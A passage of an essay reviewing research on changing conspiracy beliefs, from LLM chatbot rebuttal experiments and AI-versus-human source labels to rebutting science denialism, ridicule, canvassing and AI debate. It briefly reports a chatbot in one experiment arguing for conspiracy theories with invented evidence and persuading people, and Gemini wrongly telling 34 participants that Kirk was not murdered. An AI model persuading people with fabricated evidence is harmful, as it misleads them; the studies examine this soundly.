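Costello and colleagues used other models to code the model's messages. Belief fell about 5 points further for each standard deviation increase in the facts and counterevidence it gave, such as the fact that a rod along the top edge held out the Apollo flag. Belief also fell further when it cited sources and expert opinion. Attempts to build rapport, stories and appeals to empathy made almost no difference. These are correlations, but they agree with the experiment, in which telling the model just to inform people removed most of the rapport-building without reducing the effect on belief.

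When the researchers asked people what had persuaded them, most mentioned facts and logic. Those who weren't persuaded called the answers shallow, short on evidence or biased. People are not always good judges of why they changed their minds, so these reports add only a little evidence.

Across three pooled experiments, each extra step on a seven-point scale of trust in AI added about 2 points to the effect, but even people with low trust moved by about 11 points. This may not count against Nguyen's view that people leave echo chambers by coming to trust an outsider, because the participants were alone at a computer and had very little to lose, whereas Derek Black stood to lose a family and a movement.

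The researchers tried to find people with more at stake. Among those whose friends and relatives mostly shared the belief, it still fell by about 7 points more than in the control group. Among those who called the theory very important to their view of the world, it fell by about 10 points more, compared with 15 for everyone else, though that difference could be due to chance. Belief fell as much among people who said they had often heard arguments against their theory as among people who hadn't. But it fell somewhat less among those who remembered those arguments as weak. Perhaps bad answers had made them harder to persuade, or perhaps they were people who find most answers weak.

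The sample limits how far these results generalize. The participants were paid volunteers, better educated and less religious than Americans in general, and the researchers dropped anyone who didn't name a conspiracy theory. The sample probably didn't include people who run hoax websites. The researchers also measured the outcome as a number on a slider, and did not observe what participants told their friends.

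Most participants still believed their theory at the end. In the second experiment, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9, though some people may have moved a great deal and others not at all, and 23% of those who began above 50 finished below it. Under Bayes' rule, the average drop corresponds to evidence about twice as likely if the theory is false as if it is true. Undecided people gave about the same weight to a chatbot that argued for conspiracy theories with invented evidence. So believers do respond to reasons, but they may respond about as much to bad reasons that look good.

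### Theories that are only a few days old

Someone rebutting a claim about the Moon landings can draw on fifty years of research, but hardly any exists for a conspiracy theory that is a week old. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested rebuttal of such new theories twice, after a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in July 2024 and after another killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Each experiment began within about a week of the shooting.

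Their participants, 472 in the Trump experiment and 1,042 in the Kirk experiment, suspected a plot. Half discussed their suspicions with a version of Google's Gemini instructed to argue against them. A quarter read a list of 15 checked facts about the shooting, with sources, and the rest debated cats and dogs. Belief in the participant's own theory fell by about 7 points more after the conversation with Gemini than after the one about pets (7.0 in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment). The list of facts lowered belief by only about a point more than the conversation about pets did.

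The list was the kind of fact sheet a government or newspaper would usually publish, and its information was true and relevant. Together with the success of the single tailored message, this suggests that what matters is answering the person's own reasons, whether or not there is a conversation. None of these experiments compared a tailored message with a fact sheet on the same theory, so this remains a guess.

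After the Trump shooting, the model had few facts about the gunman to offer, so it relied less on evidence and more often said that little was known yet and that gaps in the record weren't signs of a plot. That made people less suspicious, but it didn't make them trust the official account more, perhaps because there barely was one. After the Kirk shooting, when more was known, their trust rose by about 5 points. The model also made a bad mistake in 34 of the Kirk conversations, telling people that Kirk hadn't been murdered at all. (The researchers kept those conversations in the analysis, and leaving them out changed little.)

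In the Trump experiment, 32 people dropped out of the conversation about the shooting, compared with three from the one about pets and none from the fact sheet. If believers leave because the argument annoys them, the results from those who stay will make it look more persuasive than it is. The effect held when the researchers counted everyone who left as unchanged. Under the most pessimistic assumptions, though, it was no longer clear from the first experiment that the conversation worked better than the fact sheet.

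It is uncertain whether people carried the lesson over to later events. When police found another gunman on Trump's golf course two months later, people who had discussed the first shooting had about half the odds of thinking that the truth would stay hidden. But after a mass shooting at a Michigan church, people who had discussed Kirk's death were as suspicious as everyone else.

### Does it matter who seems to be answering?

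People usually answer each other's arguments without a machine's help, so it would be useful to know whether a person can do it as well as a machine. Few people know enough to answer a stranger's theory point by point, but experimenters can test whether the same words work when the reader thinks a person wrote them.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. GPT-4o wrote the replies in both cases. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points whichever label people saw. The researchers also tried the method on other beliefs that experts reject, such as pseudoscientific ones, and belief in these fell by about 5 points. When they asked the "expert" group about the conversation afterwards, 45% wrote as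 if they had talked to a human and 21% suspected an AI.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, got a different result with theories about Covid-19. After screening, they analysed the answers of 554 British and American adults who disliked the vaccine. People who knew they were talking to an AI became about 7 points less sure of their theory, while those who thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker became about 13 points less sure. People also saw the supposed human as more neutral. The researchers had expected the AI to do better, reasoning that people lose less face by giving way to a machine.

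Their method may exaggerate the difference. They removed 87 people from the human group, nearly a third of it, for doubting that their partner was human, and people who see through a trick may also be harder to persuade. If those 87 were included and none had changed their minds, the average fall in the human group would be about 9 points, close to the AI group's 7.

Other work suggests that the effect of the label depends on what people think of the source. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people rated a model as less persuasive when researchers had led them to see it as politically biased. In the debates in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people who thought their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position than people who thought it was human, though they may have guessed "AI" because they had come to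 agree with it. These results give little reason to think that the rebuttals work only because they come from a machine.

However, the text given these human labels was always patient and well informed. A real dinner guest would have to know about the hem in the flag and stay calm while explaining it.

### Forecasters who argued for two months

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, recruited 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation by 2100. The eleven who were worried were all experts in relevant fields. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

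In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, sceptics and worriers spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and arguing online and by video. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical worrier 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worriers' from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments weren't the reason for any changes they made.

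The worriers' odds fell by a factor of 1.3 and the sceptics' rose by a factor of 1.2, while about eight minutes with a chatbot shifted conspiracy believers' odds by a factor of about 2. The forecasters moved more than the raw percentages suggest, but their initial odds differed by a factor of more than 300, so shifts of this size hardly narrowed the gap.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute traced it partly to general assumptions. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning, whereas the worriers thought about what has happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two groups closer together. The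 answer to one of the best they found would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

Neither side held a fringe view, which is probably the main reason the case differs from a conversation about the Moon landings. A hoax believer may never have heard about the bar that held out the flag. The forecasters' dispute involved no comparable fact that one side knew and the other could check in a minute. Hearing an argument again should not move someone who has already weighed it.

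Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report the same result from a larger and longer contest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. In a 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much. Karger and colleagues think this would be puzzling if the participants were ideal Bayesian reasoners, but less so if they were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, on questions where nobody would prove them wrong for decades.

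The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 shorter-term questions from that tournament that have since been resolved. The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI's progress, the superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had no clear connection with how worried they were about the long run. So the results don't yet show which side should have listened to the other.

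Scientists do somewhat better in adversarial collaborations, which are usually joint studies with a rival. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one reported a change of belief on one side or the other, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. They rarely gave up their theories, but several said they had learned when their own idea held and when their rival's did. Unlike the forecasters, they could run an experiment and look at the result.

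## Experiments on silence, ridicule and tone

In most experiments on rebuttal, someone answered a believer who was alone at a computer. But at dinner other people are listening, and you might say nothing to your friend about the flag, laugh at him or call him a conspiracy theorist. Psychologists have tested versions of all three responses, more often on bystanders than on committed believers.

### Leaving a false claim unanswered

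*Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (Schmid and Betsch, 2019) reports six online experiments with 1,773 people, mostly in Germany and the United States. In five of them, participants read about a vaccine against dysomeria, a fictional disease. They rated how likely they were to get vaccinated and, in all but the first experiment, how good an idea it was. They then heard or read an interview with a Mr Miller, who said that nobody should have to get vaccinated unless the vaccine was 100% safe. The other experiment used a similar interview about climate change.

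Participants were then randomly assigned to one of four groups. One group heard no reply, because no advocate for science took part. The others heard a Mr Smith give a topic rebuttal (official laboratories independently check every batch), a technique rebuttal (Mr Miller is asking for the impossible, since even aspirin carries some risk) or both. Then everyone gave their ratings again.

The table shows the average effects in standard deviations. A positive number means people ended up more favourable to the vaccine or to action on climate change.

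| Comparison | Attitude | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|
| After the discussion, compared with before (all groups) | −0.32 | −0.21 |
| An advocate replied, compared with no reply | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Topic rebuttal, compared with none | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Technique rebuttal, compared with none | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Both kinds, compared with only one | 0.14 | 0.09 |

The denier did the most harm when nobody answered him, and either kind of rebuttal reduced the harm. The figures in the last row are small enough to be due to chance, so an advocate can probably use whichever kind she is better at. Schmid and Betsch think technique rebuttal is easier to prepare, because deniers in many fields use the same few tricks, such as cherry-picking evidence and citing fake experts.

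The researchers had expected a technique rebuttal to work by teaching people to see through the trick, but found little sign of this. In the three experiments that measured it, people who heard one didn't rate the denier's case as noticeably weaker. Perhaps it was enough to learn that someone competent disagreed, which would also explain why a second kind of rebuttal added so little. Testing this would require a group in which the rebutter says only that he thinks the denier is wrong, and none of the six experiments had one. The experiments compared reasoned rebuttals with silence, so they can't show how much of the benefit comes from the reasons.

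People who already had little confidence in vaccines lost the most when Mr Miller went unanswered and gained the most from a reply. On a scale from 0 to 100, a rebuttal made a difference of about 12 to 15 points for them and 5 to 7 for everybody else. Among the Americans, conservatives gained more from a rebuttal than liberals did. These comparisons were exploratory, but a backfire effect would have produced the opposite pattern.

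Leaving a false claim unanswered probably does less harm when the audience already knows something about the subject. Nobody had heard of dysomeria, so Mr Miller's interview was a large part of what participants knew about the vaccine. In the climate experiment, where people had long-standing views, the denier made their attitudes slightly less favourable but had no detectable effect on what they intended to do. Most people know that astronauts went to the Moon, and one unanswered remark about a flag is unlikely to change their minds. An unanswered rumour about a drug approved last week would probably do more harm, because most listeners would know little else about the drug.

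Nobody knows how long the benefit of a reply lasts. Schmid and Betsch contacted the participants in their third experiment again after a week, but decided not to analyse the answers. The people most affected by the unanswered denier were less likely to come back, as were those best protected by the double rebuttal. Comparing the people who remained would therefore have made silence look less harmful than it was.

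### When staying away is better

Schmid and Betsch advise advocates to turn up unless refusing would cancel the event. In that case they advise refusing, because in five of the six experiments the audience usually ended up worse off even when somebody answered the denier.

In practice she will rarely be sure that refusing would cancel the debate. Suppose the debate would lower the audience's intention to get vaccinated by 15 points if nobody answered the denier and by 5 points if she did, which is roughly in line with the third experiment. If she refuses, the expected drop is 15 points multiplied by the chance that the debate goes ahead without her, so refusing is better only if that chance is below one in three.

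This calculation assumes the audience is the same size either way, as it was in the experiments, but a well-known scientist may attract people who would otherwise stay home. The experiments also did not test anyone who saw only the poster, the case that worries Levy. They do support answering a claim the audience has already heard, which is your situation at dinner.

### Outnumbering the denier and warning the audience

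Broadcasters often create false balance by inviting one speaker from each side, even when nearly all the evidence is on one side. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, tested two remedies in three laboratory experiments with 887 German students. Participants watched a mock television discussion of the dysomeria vaccine with six guests. In some versions, three guests supported the vaccine and three opposed it, and in others the split was five to one in favor.

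The larger majority made no reliable difference. In the first experiment it seemed to help slightly when an advocate answered the denier, but not in the two larger ones. Most students had noticed the numbers, since about four in five could say afterwards how many advocates there were.

The students' indifference may have been reasonable. A panel of five to one is good evidence of a consensus only if the producer chose the guests to reflect expert opinion, and the students could not know whether he had. Even in the third experiment, where all the guests spoke, the five advocates only divided up the arguments that one advocate had made before. Goldman's point about the guru's followers also applies to experts if someone else has picked them for their opinions.

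The other remedy was a warning, a short explanation of false balance that some students read before the discussion while the rest read about data protection. In both experiments that tested it, the warning reduced the harm to students' intention to get vaccinated and their confidence in the vaccine, but it reduced the harm to their general attitude in only one. The warning helped whether or not an advocate rebutted the argument, but it had a smaller effect than rebuttal. In those two experiments, rebuttal accounted for 6% to 15% of the variation in how students' ratings changed, and the warning for at most 4%.

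The warning didn't say which side had the better evidence, or even whether the coming discussion would be unbalanced. Viewers had to judge that for themselves, which makes the warning fairer than telling them whom to distrust, but also easy to misuse. Someone promoting a hoax theory could use the evidential preemption Begby describes by telling his followers that broadcasters always bring on a token expert, and they might then discount the expert.

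Warning people about a refutation can also weaken its effect. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* includes an experiment by John Banas and Gregory Miller in which people who read a refutation before they met a conspiracy theory were much less receptive to the theory, by 1.3 standard deviations when the refutation dealt with facts and 0.9 when it dealt with faulty logic. These were among the largest effects in the review. But an extra message that told people in advance what the refutation was meant to do undid part of the benefit.

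### Ridicule

Orosz and colleagues (2016), in *Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing*, recruited 813 Hungarians for an online experiment and analysed data from the 709 who listened to all the recordings. Everyone first heard a four-and-a-half-minute speech that presented Hungary as the victim of a conspiracy involving bankers, Jews and the European Union. They rated how far they agreed with its claims, heard another recording of about three minutes, and then rated the claims again.

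One group heard a reply that used figures and pointed out logical flaws. Another heard a speaker mock people who believe such things, including those who think lizard men run the world. A third heard an appeal for sympathy with the people accused in the theories, which compared the persecution of Jews with that of the early Christians. A control group heard a weather forecast.

Agreement fell by 0.13 standard deviations after the rational reply and by 0.11 after the ridicule, but did not fall reliably after the appeal for sympathy. At the end, people who heard the rational reply were 0.27 standard deviations below the control group. Those who heard the ridicule were 0.20 below the control group, which just missed statistical significance. With about 175 people in each group, the experiment could not reliably detect a difference between two recordings smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations,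 so it doesn't show whether reasons work better than ridicule.

The experiment also doesn't show what ridicule does on its own, because the mocking speech addressed the same logical flaws as the rational one and so contained a partial rebuttal. It also mocked other people. A listener who half believed the speech about bankers could laugh at the lizard men and decide that he wasn't like the people who believed in them, which is how Orosz and colleagues thought ridicule would work. Your friend can't distance himself in that way if you are laughing at him. The appeal for sympathy asked for kindness towards the accused, so its failure isn't evidence about the effect of being kind to believers.

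Orosz and colleagues cite Stetson Kennedy, who exposed the Ku Klux Klan's secret rituals in the 1940s, as a historical example of successful ridicule. They say that recruitment fell to nothing within two weeks. The example is weak because the story comes largely from Kennedy, and later writers found that he had embellished his exploits.

Ten years later, the wider evidence favours giving reasons. Stasielowicz told Dolan that checking specific claims tends to work better than ridicule. But few researchers have tested ridicule, and Orosz and colleagues measured beliefs only immediately after the recordings. A joke could easily have a different effect a month later, when the listener has forgotten the laughter or is still angry about it.

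Some indirect evidence suggests that shutting people out can strengthen their belief in conspiracies. *The efficacy of interventions* describes experiments in which participants led to feel ostracised came to believe more in conspiracies behind political events, while those led to think about pain did not. The effect disappeared when ostracised participants reflected on values that mattered to them. The review gives no effect sizes, and the participants were not ostracised for their beliefs. But the results fit Nguyen's view that people in an echo chamber need someone outside it whom they can trust, and ridiculing a friend may leave them with one fewer such person.

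### Attacks on the speaker, and the label "conspiracy theory"

You might instead warn the rest of the table about the people behind the friend's video. The best experiments on such attacks concern scientists, who are usually the targets of cranks. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, gave 439 students and 199 other adults a series of scientific claims. Each claim came with criticism of the evidence, an attack on the scientist or both. Attacks on the scientist did about as much damage as criticism of the evidence, and alleging a conflict of interest did about as much as alleging fraud.

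The participants couldn't check the claims, so facts about the scientist were relevant, and the results don't show that people can't tell an argument from an insult. But the participants seem to have weighed those facts badly. Many honest researchers take money from industry, and very few invent data, so fraud should have reduced trust in a scientist far more than industry funding did. *Ad hominem attacks on scientists can be as damaging as critiques* (Fradera, 2018) reports that past bad behaviour counted against a claim whether or not it was directly relevant.

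Barnes told PsyPost (2018) that the finding needed replication. He also said that websites attacking vaccines seem to mention conflicts of interest often, which might explain some of their success. If he is right, pointing out conflicts of interest would probably also work against people who sell fringe theories. But it would work about as well against an honest speaker as against a fraud, and listeners who learn to judge by motives will judge doctors that way too.

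In two 2016 experiments by the psychologist Michael Wood, calling a claim a conspiracy theory made little or no difference to how much people believed it. He first asked 150 people to rate how likely various claims were, labelling the claims as conspiracy theories for some people and as ideas for others. He then gave 802 people a made-up news story about political corruption that called the accusations either "corruption allegations" or "conspiracy theories". Wood had expected the label to put people off. He suggested that films may have made conspiracy theories seem romantic, or that people now use the term for any suspicion about politicians.

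Karen Douglas and colleagues later found that people mostly call an account a conspiracy theory because they already disbelieve it, rather than disbelieving it because of the label. Bystanders who hear you use the label therefore mostly learn your opinion. None of these experiments tested the effect of applying the label to a person, as you would by saying it to your friend.

### Tone and listening

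Schmid and Betsch found one hint about tone by accident. In their third experiment, they changed the technique rebuttal to end with the advocate saying that the denier's claims were "not tenable". This version had no detectable effect, and people who heard it on its own thought worse of the advocate's character than people who heard the other rebuttals. Schmid and Betsch suspected that the line sounded too dismissive and replaced it with a recommendation to get vaccinated. The line may not have been the cause, since effects vary between experiments, but an advocate loses nothing by leaving the line out.

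Advice on talking to friends and relatives usually covers much more than avoiding harsh language. *Engaging with conspiracy believers* (Douglas, Sutton and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with questions such as when the person first came to believe the theory, showing that you are listening, and backing off if they feel pushed. This advice draws partly on the experience of people who work with political extremists. The paper also describes five studies in which Julia Minson and colleagues trained supporters of vaccination to respond receptively to people with doubts. The doubters found the trained supporters more reasonable and trustworthy, and were more willing to talk to them about vaccines. That helps if you want another conversation, but it doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

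The best field evidence comes from deep canvassing, in which campaigners talk to voters on their doorsteps for about ten minutes, ask about their experiences without judging them, and tell stories of their own. A 2014 paper in *Science* reported that such conversations changed views on same-sex marriage, but the journal retracted it in 2015 after David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow showed that its data were almost certainly fabricated. Broockman and Kalla then tested the method with 501 voters in Miami and found that a single conversation reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

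In 2020 Kalla and Broockman published three more experiments, in which 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 voters. In one, conversations about unauthorised immigrants that used arguments alone had no effect. Adding a non-judgemental exchange of stories to the same conversations made attitudes less hostile for at least four months. The effect was small, at 0.08 standard deviations, which is half the average Stasielowicz found for conspiracy beliefs, but doorstep conversations with strangers are a harder test than a survey.

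Those conversations combined storytelling with listening, so it was unclear which of them mattered. In 2025 Erik Santoro, Broockman, Kalla and Roni Porat ran an experiment in which nearly 1,500 people each had a roughly ten-minute video conversation about unauthorised immigrants. They independently varied whether the persuader told a moving story and whether the persuader listened attentively and without judgement. The story changed attitudes, and the change lasted at least five weeks. Good listening made people think better of the persuader but did not make the story more persuasive.

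This is evidence against the idea that people will change their minds if somebody hears them out, but it doesn't show that listening is useless. You can't answer your friend's reasons until you know what they are, and the chatbots that reduced conspiracy beliefs began by asking for them. A friend who feels heard may also stay in touch for longer than five weeks.

This also doesn't mean you should tell your friend a story. In the chatbot experiments, facts accounted for most of the persuasion, and stories and appeals to empathy had almost no effect. In the doorstep experiments, arguments alone failed. The most likely explanation is that the experiments measured different outcomes. Hostility to immigrants is largely a feeling about a group of people, and a voter can keep it after conceding every fact. The Moon hoax theory is a claim about what happened, and it rests on things that facts can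 explain, such as a rippling flag. QAnon probably has some of both, which may be why Fantl and McCormick found that case so hard.

### Asking questions without giving an answer

Street epistemology means asking people how they came to hold a belief, and how reliable that method is, without arguing against the belief. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* describes an experiment on people who rated their belief in a conspiracy theory between 6 and 9 out of 10. Some discussed it with a chatbot that asked for their reasons and then their doubts. Others wrote down either their reasons or their doubts without a chatbot.

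Belief fell in all these groups, and none did reliably better than the others. The researchers measured the fall against people's own earlier ratings, and they had chosen people whose first ratings were high, so some of the fall may be the usual drift towards the middle when people answer a question twice. Belief did not change among people with the strongest general tendency to see conspiracies, or among those who said it was extremely important to them that their belief was accurate.

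Another group reflected on doubts about ordinary claims, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, and their belief in those claims fell by about as much. So reflection can make people less sure of true claims as well as false ones. Your friend who thinks NASA faked the landings could use these questions to make his niece less certain that they were real.

Asking questions has a serious weakness compared with rebuttal, because questions alone don't favor the truth unless people go on to look for answers. When an AI had to stick to the truth in the experiments by Costello and colleagues, it was considerably more persuasive against conspiracy theories than for them. Fantl's complaint about the Listening Project also applies to asking questions, unless you tell your friend that you disagree.

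### Hearing both sides

Some experiments give bystanders an argument for the false side together with a reply, and ask them which is right. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views about Covid-19 and had them judge factual claims about it. Some judges heard two AI systems argue opposite sides, while others consulted a single AI that argued for one answer, which might be wrong.

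Judges who heard a debate were about 10% more accurate than those who had a single adviser. The advantage was about 15% for people with mainstream views and about 5% for sceptics, so debate helped even people who began on the wrong side.

This seems to conflict with Schmid and Betsch, whose audiences usually came out of a discussion worse off than they went in, but the two studies made different comparisons. Schmid and Betsch compared people with how they had been before they heard a denier, when most had a favourable view of a vaccine that the researchers had described as recommended. Rahman and colleagues compared hearing both sides with hearing one side that might be wrong. A debate can be worse than never hearing a bad argument and still be better than hearing it unopposed.

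The judges also had to reach a verdict on each claim, so they had more reason to weigh the two sides than someone half listening to a radio programme. The debaters were equally fluent, which is seldom true when a geologist debates a professional hoax promoter. The result is therefore a better guide to a classroom exercise or a careful written exchange than to a live debate.

### A friend, over months

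Almost none of this research looks at how a committed believer feels about a theory a year after being dismissed by a friend or relative. Douglas and colleagues call the research on what works between individuals "very limited", and the studies they cite are mostly about strangers or people with doubts about vaccines. Orosz's participants listened to a recording, and Mr Miller's audience had never met him. The canvassing research did follow people for months, but the canvassers didn't know them, and no voters were randomly assigned to be insulted.

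Testing this in families would be hard. Researchers can't ethically ask people to mock a relative for a year, and if they only observe families, they will struggle to separate cause from effect, because believers whose relatives have given up on them may have been the most stubborn to begin with. A feasible experiment would recruit people who already want help, such as members of an online forum for relatives of QAnon believers. Half could learn to answer specific claims patiently, while the other half carried on as before and got the training later. An interviewer who doesn't know which group each family was in could then ask the believers what they think after six months and after a year.

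Even that would compare patient answers with whatever families already do, probably a mixture of arguing, joking and changing the subject. To learn about dismissal, the researchers would have to record how each conversation went and rely on relatives to admit when they had laughed.
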